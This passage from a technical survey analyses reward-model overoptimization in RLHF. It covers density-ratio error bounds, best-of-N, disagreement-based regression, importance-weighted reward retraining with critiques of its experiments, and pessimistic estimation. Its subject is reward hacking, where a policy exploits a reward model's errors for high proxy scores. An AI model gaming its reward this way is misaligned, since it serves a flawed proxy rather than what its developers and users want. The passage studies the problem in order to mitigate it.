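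With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $N = 16$, the worst-case squared error is thus 0.16 instead of 0.01. Best-of-N gets fairly close to this without an adversary. If $f_{\text{bad}}$ scores the draws, at least one of the 16 falls in the overrated sixteenth 64% of the time. The average predicted approval rises from 52% to 75% while the true rate stays at 50%, and the squared error is about 0.098, ten times the error on the source. If $f_{\text{bad}}$ had underrated that sixteenth by the same amount, its source error would have been the same, but best-of-16 would almost never have picked from it, so the error would have nearly disappeared after selection.

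*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy in true reward. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as $1/N$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. This term grows without limit as $N$ increases, and the paper constructs cases in which the shortfall grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Because $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ includes error from every cause, best-of-N can amplify estimation error in the same way as misspecification.

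Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no cap like $N$ on the density ratio. The odd response that went from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of the output has a density ratio of 6,900. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 69, which is useless because the squared error of predictions between $-1$ and $1$ cannot exceed 4.

### What carries over to comparisons

Amortila and colleagues leave losses other than squared error to future work, but the simple half of their argument also holds for the logistic loss. Like squared error, the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions is never negative, so moving from source to target multiplies the avoidable loss by at most $C$. In the three-length example, the fitted line's avoidable loss rises eightfold, from 0.041 on the source to 0.328 on the target, which is below the ninefold limit set by the largest density ratio. The class also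 contains a safer line, $\theta = 0$, whose avoidable loss is 0.111 on every mix of pairs.

For pairs, the density ratios of the two responses multiply, so if the target compares two independent best-of-16 outputs, the limit is $16^2 = 256$. If one response in each pair still comes from the starting policy, the limit stays 16. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a bound of the second kind, where the error in pairwise win rates grows by at most a factor of $N$.

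An error in win probability is also different from an error in reward. A lead of five points in reward gives a win probability of 99.3% and a lead of seven points gives 99.9%, so a reward model can be two points off on the lead while its predicted probability is off by less than 0.01. An $\varepsilon$ measured on probabilities therefore only weakly constrains the rewards of lopsided pairs.

Finally, the bound assumes the worst possible target, with all its mass on inputs where the density ratio is $C$ and the fit is at its worst. Most shifts will be milder. Random fitting errors may also offset the misspecification. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the target error into misspecification, estimation error and a cross term, which is negative when the two errors point in opposite directions. If the best function in the class overrates a response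 by 0.1 and the fitted function scores it 0.05 lower, the fitted function overrates it by only 0.05. The paper adds a cross term to the bound of Amortila and colleagues, and uses it to choose training inputs on which the two errors tend to cancel.

### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues designed a method, disagreement-based regression, that removes $C$ from the misspecification term without any knowledge of the target. In the two-function example, $f_{\text{bad}}$ wins because many small gains over $\bar f$ outweigh one large error. The method prevents such trades by choosing

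$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F}\,\max_{g \in \mathcal F}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \ge \tau\big\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 - (g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is a candidate and $g$ is a challenger from the same class. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ includes only examples on which $f$ and $g$ differ by at least $\tau$. The bracket measures how much worse $f$ does than $g$. The method selects the candidate whose strongest challenger beats it by the smallest margin.

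With $\tau = 0.2$ in the example, the predictions on fifteen sixteenths of the responses are 50% and 60%, which are too close to pass the filter. On the rest they are 89% and 60%, and $\bar f$ has a smaller error there than $f_{\text{bad}}$, so the method keeps $\bar f$.

The same reasoning applies to larger classes. Wherever $f$ and $\bar f$ differ by at least $2\varepsilon$, $f$ is at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth and $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from it, so $\bar f$ never does worse than $f$ in expectation on an example that passes the filter. Wherever they differ by less than $\tau$, $f$ is within $\tau + \varepsilon$ of the truth, so ignoring the example does little harm.

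With $\tau = 3\varepsilon$, the target error is at most $17\varepsilon^2$ plus an estimation term of the same order as before, $C\log|\mathcal F|/n$. Setting $\tau = 2\varepsilon$ lowers 17 to 10, but the estimation term then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. These constants matter at moderate shifts. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $17\varepsilon^2$ is 0.17, slightly worse than the least-squares bound of 0.16 for best-of-16 with unlimited data. At larger density ratios, the method has a better bound than least squares.

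The main drawback is computational. The filter switches on and off abruptly, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and the researchers do not think it is tractable as written. They also considered easier alternatives. Blending $f_{\text{bad}}$ with $\bar f$ still leaves a target error of up to 0.0625 in the example, and this error grows with $C$. Minimizing the largest error instead of the average error fails when labels are noisy. If the true approval rate is 25%, then on a single thumbs up the correct prediction is off by 0.75 and a prediction of 50% is off by only 0.5, so the method selects 50%.

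### Importance weighting and its variance

If developers know the density ratio, importance weighting removes the factor $C$ more directly. Weighted least squares converges to the function with the smallest target error, which is at most the $\varepsilon^2$ of $\bar f$. The following table gives the guarantees with unlimited data.

| Method | Target error at most | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $C = 16$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C = 1{,}000$ | Needs the density ratio |
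|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $C\varepsilon^2$ | 0.16 | 0.10 | No |
| Disagreement-based regression | $17\varepsilon^2$ | 0.17 | 0.0017 | No |
| Weighted least squares | $\varepsilon^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Yes |

For best-of-N, the ratio is unusually easy to estimate because it depends only on where a response's score ranks among the starting policy's responses. Developers can estimate it by scoring a sample of those responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* applies the formula to the starting policy's data to estimate the quality of best-of-N outputs. Refitting the reward model changes the scores, though, and therefore the ratio. Amortila and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the target, so the weights can't be fixed in advance.

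Even when the ratio is known, weighting makes the fit noisier. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the mean squared weight to get the equivalent number of unweighted examples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N, which is the mean squared weight minus one. The bound implies a mean squared weight of at most $N^2/(2N-1)$, or 8.3 for $N = 16$, so 100,000 single responses are equivalent to roughly 12,000 unweighted ones. If both responses in each pair come from best-of-16, the mean squared weight is about 68, and 100,000 pairs are equivalent to about 1,500. For the odd response under reinforcement learning, the mean squared weight is about 4,800, and 100,000 examples are equivalent to 21.

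Ge and colleagues prove a guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood that holds under misspecification. For a model with $d$ parameters, the excess loss on the target, relative to the best model in the class, is with high probability at most a constant times

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(G_w H_w^{-1}\big)\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}, \qquad G_w = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(x)^2\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}\big], \quad H_w = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\nabla^2\ell\big].$$

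Here $\ell$ is the log loss, with its derivatives taken at the best parameters for the target. $G_w$ measures the noise in the weighted gradient, and its squared weights cause the extra variance. $H_w$ is the curvature of the target loss. The straight line in the three-length example has one parameter, so the trace is a ratio of two numbers, about 7.5, compared with 1 for comparisons drawn from the target. With 1,000 source comparisons, the expected excess loss from this noise is about 0.004, while weighting removes a shift bias of 0.287, so weighting is clearly worthwhile in this case.

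The amount of data the guarantee requires grows with the upper bound on the density ratio. Ge and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, but only for a case they constructed for the purpose.

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and restrict how far the policy moves. Huang and colleagues propose a sampling method in which a response's density ratio grows linearly with its score, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty, and is zero below a cutoff. They prove that, with this method, drawing more samples cannot push the true reward below a fixed level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of their method did not decline. However, the restriction also holds back responses that deserve their high scores but that the starting policy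 rarely produces.

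## The case that a misspecified network is the cause

The bounds on misspecification error limit the harm that a misspecified reward model can do, but they do not show whether real reward models are misspecified. Ackermann and colleagues assume they are, and interpret overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. As a remedy, they refit the reward model to the existing comparisons with importance weighting, which needs no new labels.

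### The argument

Here the source is the starting policy's responses and the target is the current policy's, and $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ are the best parameters for each. If the human reward lies outside the model class, shift bias will usually appear as soon as the policy has moved. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy to raise the reward computed with $\theta_S$, so it generally moves the policy in a somewhat wrong direction. Neither more comparisons from the starting policy nor more reinforcement learning would fix this.

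A well-specified model class has no bias from distribution shift, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption about the human reward. Ackermann and colleagues support this assumption only with the analogy behind the gold-reward setup, which treats human judgement as a very large reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method, provides a cleaner theoretical case. It trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the policy's limits restrict which rewards it can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses, unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. DPO can make the policy better or worse than it was at the start, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. If comparisons of the first two responses greatly outnumber the rest, DPO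 learns the desired rewards. An accurate separate reward model would have led to an improvement in the same example, so the result shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not that it happens with separate reward models.

The argument can be tested by weighting the old comparisons. Weighting only adds noise to a well-specified fit, so if it improves the reward model, the class is probably misspecified. However, developers usually stop training a network before it reaches the minimum of the loss, which can act like a penalty on large parameters. As with ridge regression, the fit may then depend on the input distribution even if the class contains the true reward.

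### Weights, stages and a moving reference

The method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, have them labelled, and train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Train the policy against this reward model until it has generated 100,000 responses.
3. Compute the density ratio of each original pair from the current and starting policies' probabilities of its responses.
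4. Retrain the reward model on the original pairs with these ratios as weights.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and go back to step 2.

In theory, the weights are out of date after every policy update, but retraining that often would take too much computation. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which after retraining should be near the current policy, so the researchers move the KL reference there. They also reset the optimizer and the value function, a network that estimates the expected reward and is out of date because its estimates are based on the old reward model. With three stages, the whole process took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

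Ackermann and colleagues prove that step 4 is consistent. Suppose that the loss on a pair is at most $C_\ell$ and its weight at most $W$. With probability $1-\delta$, the loss of the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$ on the current policy's responses exceeds that of $\theta_T$ by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_n + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random noise. For networks with bounded parameters, both this complexity and the whole bound shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The result guarantees only the best reward model in the class, and the researchers note that the policy may still not converge to the optimal one.

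### A network with four hidden units

The first experiment replaces responses with points in a square. The true reward includes two sine waves, one along each axis, which complete six and nine cycles across the square. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. Each unit contributes one smooth step, so the network cannot fit the waves and is misspecified.

The starting policy drew points from a normal distribution centred on the middle of the square. With ordinary training, the true reward improved at first and then worsened, while the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's points less and less accurately. Ackermann and colleagues then retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, using the raw density ratios as weights, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. This matches the theory's prediction, but the researchers chose a network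 that could not represent the reward.

### Summarization and chat

Ackermann and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short requests from AlpacaFarm, a chatbot dataset. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, including 278,496 for summarization. The policies came from Pythia and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available language models. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The largest used GRPO, which replaces the value function with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

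The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The judge is the gold model except in the last row, where GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the training data and judged the results.

| Task and policy | Reward model size | Starting policy | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
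| Summarization, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 1B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Summarization, Pythia 1B, GPT-4.1 nano | 1B | 30.1% | 57.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

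The method beat ordinary training in every row. On summarization, the three-stage version and PPO generated the same number of responses, so longer training does not explain the difference. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it to 74.9%. The GPT-4.1 nano result is reassuring because it does not depend on the gold model. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 nano each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

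Only the first row averages several runs, using three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages. The gain of 10.7 points is therefore much larger than the noise, but the gains of about three points on chat may not be.

If limited capacity were the main problem, the gain should be smaller for larger reward models. The table shows no such pattern, since the largest gain, 28.1 points, came with the largest reward model. But PPO did unusually badly with that model, 17.5 points below DPO, and the researchers had not tuned PPO's KL penalty for it. All the reward models were also much smaller than the gold model, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a reward model matches the gold model's capacity.

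### The leftover terms in the bound

Ackermann and colleagues also give a bound that is supposed to show that ordinary training stays worse than weighted training even with unlimited data. In that limit, it reads

$$L_T(\theta_S) - L_T(\theta_T) \;\le\; \underbrace{L_T(\theta_S) - L_S(\theta_S)}_{(a)} + \underbrace{L_S(\theta_T) - L_T(\theta_T)}_{(b)},$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the expected losses on the starting policy's and the current policy's responses. The researchers write that (a) and (b) are both positive whenever the two policies differ, by the definition of the minimizers. This is not true in general. Term (a) compares the loss of one reward model on two sets of pairs, and it is negative if the new pairs are easier to judge.

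Suppose the class is well-specified and the true lead is one point in every source pair and three points in every target pair. The true parameters minimize both losses, so each loss equals the label entropy, which is 0.582 on the source and 0.191 on the target. Then (a) is $-0.391$ and (b) is $+0.391$, so they sum to zero. The sum is zero for any well-specified class, as the classical result requires.

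In practice, (a) can also be negative. In a 2026 experiment, described below, training moved a policy to responses on which its fixed reward model had a lower loss than on the starting policy's responses.

The bound is easy to repair. Rearranging the four losses gives

$$(a) + (b) = \big[L_T(\theta_S) - L_T(\theta_T)\big] + \big[L_S(\theta_T) - L_S(\theta_S)\big],$$

and both of these brackets really are non-negative by the definition of the minimizers. The first is the shift bias. The second is the loss from using the target's best parameters on the source. For the straight line in the three-length example, each is 0.287, so the bound is 0.574, twice the true shift bias. The sum is positive only if no single reward model is best on both policies' responses, which again requires misspecification. The bound therefore gives no independent reason to believe that reward models are misspecified.

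### How strong the weights were

The consistency proof uses raw density ratios as weights, but the language model experiments used weights much closer to 1. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so raw ratios can be enormous. For a pair of responses with 106 tokens each, the maximum in the chat experiments, an average factor of 1.6 per token gives a ratio of about $e^{100}$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the ratios to the power $\eta = 0.001$, which turns $e^{100}$ into about 1.1.

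In the main runs, they also divided by a mixture of 90% source and 10% target, which caps the ratio at 10 before they apply the exponent, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002. Weights could fall below 1, but even a pair with a ratio of $e^{-100}$ kept a weight of 0.90. If half the pairs had that weight and the other half had a weight of 1, the effective mix would change from 50:50 to about 47.5:52.5.

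The exact solution for the optimized policy shows how little this corrects. At the optimum, a response's density ratio is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Raising it to the power 0.001 makes it proportional to $e^{\hat r/(1000\beta)}$, as it would be for a policy trained with a KL penalty a thousand times as strong. With the flattened weights, the odd response that grew from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of the output would count as if it had reached only 1.01 in 10,000. In the three-length example, the flattened weights would move the straight line's $\theta$ by less than 0.001, but correcting the shift requires moving it from $+0.78$ to $-0.78$.

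In an appendix, Ackermann and colleagues say that for responses of 106 tokens, $\eta = 0.001$ roughly gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens needs an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, and one over the tokens of both responses needs about 0.005. The exponent they used is less than a quarter of either value.

They tried larger exponents in two-stage runs that used a version of Pythia 1B without the mixture. Ordinary PPO reached 64.4% in this comparison.

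| Exponent $\eta$ | Weight of a pair with raw ratio $e^{100}$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

The win rate is no higher with $\eta = 0.03$, where the correction is substantial, than with $\eta = 0.001$, where there is almost no correction. If the weights caused the gain, it should grow with the exponent $\eta$, at least until noise outweighed the benefit. The reported ablations don't include the natural comparison, $\eta = 0$, which gives every pair a weight of 1 and retrains the reward model without any correction.

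Results for another weighted method, weighted preference optimization, are also mixed. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, without dividing by the starting policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the starting policy was uniform. They report that the method consistently improves on DPO, but in their own results it beat DPO in three of the six gold-model settings and lost in the other three, including both chat settings.

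### Moving the reference without retraining

Since the method changes several things at once, Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on summarization with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

| Method | Reward model | KL reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | Starting policy | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the optimizer and value function | Original | Starting policy | 60.0% |
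| PPO with a moving reference | Original | Moves | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | Retrained with weights | Moves | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | Retrained with weights | Moves | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points that separate PPO from the three-stage method. The two-stage method adds 1.1 points to that 7.9, less than the spread between seeds in the main experiment. The three-stage method adds 4.2 points to the same 7.9, which is more plausibly an effect of retraining but still comes from one seed.

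The shift argument justifies moving the reference on the grounds that the retrained reward model is accurate near the current policy. It therefore does not explain why the move helps in this ablation, where the researchers never retrained the reward model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) offers a simpler reason for the same technique in reasoning tasks: the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so the policy barely changes until the reference moves.

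That account suggests that a weaker penalty would work just as well. In theory it should, because each stage multiplies the response probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, up to normalization. After $k$ stages with the same reward model, the result is

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{k\hat r(s,a)/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum of a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived this equivalence and then found that it fails in practice. With a penalty of 0.3 and five moves of the reference, the policy reached roughly the same proxy reward as with a fixed reference and a penalty of 0.06, but a much higher gold reward. Lowering the penalty in steps helped less than moving the reference.

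All three people who developed the original method co-wrote the 2026 study, which explains the gain without any change to the reward model. It attributes the gain to flatter optima, meaning policies whose score barely drops when their parameters change slightly. The supporting theory assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, so a reward model that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, if their true rewards differ by at most one point and the reward model scores them more than three points apart, the avoidable loss on that pair is at least 0.098. Flat optima make such pairs rarer in the policy's output. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

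In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses fell late in each stage, along with the size of the gradient, even though the reward model stayed fixed. Ackermann and colleagues then penalized large gradients while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. With a strong penalty, the loss dropped below its value on the starting policy's responses, which makes term (a) negative. Distribution shift can therefore help or harm, depending on where the policy moves.

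This explanation works equally well whether the reward model's errors come from misspecification or from too little data. Too little data may even explain a sharp false peak better, because a very limited model class tends to produce smooth errors, while a flexible network can give extreme scores to responses that were rare in its training data.

On the same summarization task and with the same gold model, a moving reference raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%. That is higher than the 73.6% the full method reached in the earlier study, but the later study used GRPO and tuned the penalty for each method. Pythia 2.8B improved from 68.5% to 76.4%, and the smallest Qwen model improved from 54.1% to 70.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

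### Replies open to the authors

Defenders of the original account can cite the Qwen 1.5B result. In the earlier study, the full method raised this model's win rate on summarization from 80.5% to 89.6%. If a moving reference does nothing for Qwen 1.5B, retraining the reward model may have produced that gain. Chat results weakly support the same explanation. In Ackermann and colleagues' later experiments on AlpacaFarm, a moving reference gave a slightly higher win rate than a fixed reference for one model size and a lower win rate for two others, whereas the full method had improved both chat models.

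But the benefit may come from retraining itself rather than from weighting. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will usually make somewhat different mistakes, for example because it saw the data in a different order. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may be less able to exploit the second's. Ensembles of reward models are useful for the same reason, and this effect requires only estimation error, not misspecification. An unweighted retraining run would separate the two explanations.

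The closest comparison in Ackermann and colleagues' study is with a method that retrains the reward model on new responses from the current policy and labels them itself. For each prompt, it generates ten responses, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a member of the largest group as the winner if that group is large enough. On summarization with Pythia 1B, this method did worse than PPO, at 57.1% against 62.9%. Retraining therefore does not always help, but this method is a poor substitute for the missing control because it also changes the data and may add wrong labels.

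The authors could also defend the weak weights on the grounds that raw ratios as large as $e^{100}$ would leave only a handful of pairs with any influence, so they had to flatten them somewhat. The language model experiments could then apply only a small part of the correction, while the two-dimensional task would show what the full correction can do. This is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the experiments as evidence about the cause. A model class may be badly misspecified even if nearly uniform weights do nothing to correct it, and the observed gains may have other causes.

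A more direct test is whether one reward model can fit both distributions. If the model class is too limited, a model trained on both must compromise, and it should do worse on the target than a model trained on the target alone. Wu and Choudhury (2025) report the numbers for this test in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, although they collected them for another purpose. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on English questions and answers from Reddit and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations.

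On Korean legal questions, the model trained only on English was 60% accurate, while the model trained only on Korean and the model trained on both languages were each 69% accurate. Across three subjects and three languages, the model trained on both languages matched or beat the model trained only on the target language in all nine cases. In a harder transfer, from short arguments to full student essays, the correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for the model trained only on arguments, 0.857 for the model trained only on essays and 0.860 for the model trained on both. Training only on arguments therefore gave poor results on essays, even though the same architecture could fit both together.

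The joint models were also trained on more data, which could hide a small compromise. A defender of the misspecification account can reply that translations and essays are ordinary text, whereas optimization searches for the reward model's errors. The corresponding test for overoptimization would collect new comparisons of an optimized policy's responses and train two reward models, one on these comparisons alone and the other on these plus the original data. It would then check whether the second model does worse on the optimized policy's responses.

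## The case that too little data is the cause

A reward model can mislead a policy even if the model class contains the true reward, because developers fit the model to a finite number of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking as optimization that queries the reward model where preference data constrain it poorly. If that is right, developers who cannot collect more comparisons should at least be more cautious where they have few.

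### The error that remains in a well-specified class

Ge and colleagues calculate how large the estimation error is when the target distribution is fixed. Their answer depends on the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. It is the average curvature of the log loss at the true parameters. If the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from the truth, even a modest sample locates the minimum well. For a reward that is linear in a feature vector $\phi$, a comparison of responses $a$ and $b$ contributes

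$$\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,v v^\top, \qquad v = \phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true lead of $a$ over $b$. A comparison therefore informs the fit only about features in which the two responses differ. It is also most informative when they are evenly matched. The factor in front is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a lead of one point and 0.007 for a lead of five.

Let $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ be the Fisher information averaged over the source and the target. With $n$ source comparisons, the errors in the fitted parameters have a covariance of about $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$. Near its minimum, the target loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature $\mathcal I_T$. Combining the two gives the expected avoidable loss on the target:

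$$\mathbb E\big[L_T(\hat\theta)-L_T(\theta^*)\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \mathcal I_T(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big] \approx \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{2n}.$$

Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough data, plain maximum likelihood achieves this rate up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can beat the rate by more than a constant factor, even if it knows the target distribution. Unlike their lower bound for the misspecified case, this lower bound holds for every source and target that meet some smoothness conditions.

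Without shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. In linear regression with $d$ independent inputs of variance 1, moving the mean of the inputs by a vector $\alpha$ raises the trace from $d$ to $d + \|\alpha\|^2$. With 4,096 inputs, moving the mean 64 standard deviations in one direction merely doubles the error. The density ratio has no upper limit here, so a bound that multiplies the estimation error by the largest ratio would be useless.

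A shift can be harmful even in a direction that doesn't affect the labels. Ge and colleagues show this for logistic regression, where the trace grows with the square of such a shift. Suppose annotators don't care about emoji, and few training responses contain any. The fitted coefficient for emoji is then mostly noise, and a policy that fills its answers with emoji multiplies that noise in the reward.

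These guarantees hold only above a minimum sample size. For large shifts in the regression example, this minimum is of order $d^3$, or about 70 billion examples for $d = 4{,}096$. The threshold for logistic regression is even higher, though Ge and colleagues concede that it may not be tight. The formula gives no useful number for a network with billions of trainable parameters, so it is better read as describing how shift and sample size interact in simple models.

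### The parabola with few comparisons

In the three-length example, the parabola has two parameters for two kinds of pair, so it reproduces the observed win rate of each kind exactly. The trace is then the sum, over the two kinds, of the target share divided by the source share:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}+\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 9.1.$$

With 1,000 comparisons drawn from the source, the expected avoidable loss on the target is 0.0046. With 1,000 drawn from the target, it is 0.0010, so each source comparison is worth only about 22% of a target comparison.

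With 100 source comparisons, only about ten are between lengths 1 and 2. The shorter response should win 73% of these, but there is about a 3% chance that the longer response wins most of the ten and a 7% chance of a tie. There is also a 4% chance that the shorter response wins all ten, which makes the fitted lead infinite unless developers penalize large parameters.

If the longer response wins six of the ten comparisons, the fitted parabola scores length 2 above length 1 by $\log(6/4)$, or 0.41 points. A policy optimized hard against this parabola writes responses of length 2, which have a true reward of 0, when it could have earned a true reward of 1.

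### Why optimization is worse than a fixed shift

A target distribution fixed in advance includes both overrated and underrated responses. Optimizing against the reward model makes the overrated responses more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the errors no longer cancel.

Suppose there are 100 unusual styles of answer, each truly one point worse than the ordinary style, and the data contain ten comparisons of each with the ordinary style. Each unusual style has about a 3% chance of winning a majority of its comparisons, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 94%, and the optimizer will find it. The same selection inflates scores. If 16 equally good responses have independent scoring errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring response is overrated by 1.8 points on average. With 1,000 responses, it is overrated by 3.2 points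 on average.

A low average error on the source therefore gives little protection. The odd response went from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of the output because its score was five points too high, but that error adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error on the source. The response would appear about twice in a test set of 10,000 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version for methods that can only sample from the starting policy and query the reward model. For any such method, there are cases in which it falls short of a better policy by at least

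$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$$

in true reward. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is again the reward model's mean squared error, and $C$, which must be at least 16, limits the better policy's average density ratio. With a mean squared error of 0.01 and $C = 100$, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

In some cases, best-of-N does worse than this even with the best choice of $N$, because its shortfall shrinks only as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, a thousand times as much data cuts that shortfall by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 32 for the best possible method.

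### A plain estimate that fails and a cautious one that works

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give a small example in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* in which the plain estimate can fail in a well-specified class. One prompt has four responses, and the reward is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, with true values $\theta_1 = -1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.1$.

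| Response | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | $n-1$, all with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | One, with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | None |

A single comparison determines the sign of the fitted $\theta_1$. The worse response $a_2$ wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, the fitted $\theta_1$ is positive, the reward model ranks $a_1$ or $a_2$ first, and the policy loses at least one point compared with $a_4$. The average loss therefore stays at about 0.27 or more however large $n$ becomes. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

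This does not contradict the consistency of maximum likelihood, which assumes a fixed source distribution. In the example, the share of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$ falls as $1/n$. If it stayed at even 1%, the probability of failure would approach zero as $n$ grew.

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimate, which gives each response the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. For a single prompt, it amounts to subtracting a penalty:

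$$\hat r(a) - c_n\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi(a)-\phi_0\big)\big\|.$$

$\Sigma$ is the average of $vv^\top$ over the training comparisons, $\phi_0$ is the feature vector of a reference response, and $c_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If $a_3$ is the reference, $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ from it in $x_1$, which varies in only one comparison, so their penalty does not shrink as $n$ grows.

The response $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ only in $x_2$, exactly as $a_1$ differs from $a_2$, so all $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are evidence about $a_4$, even though $a_4$ never appears in the data. The penalty on $a_4$ therefore shrinks, and with high probability the pessimistic policy's loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

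Ge and colleagues' result that no method beats plain maximum likelihood is compatible with this, because they measure the average loss on a fixed target, whereas Zhu and colleagues measure the true reward of whichever response scores highest. An estimate can be as accurate as possible on average and still give its highest score to a response with low true reward.

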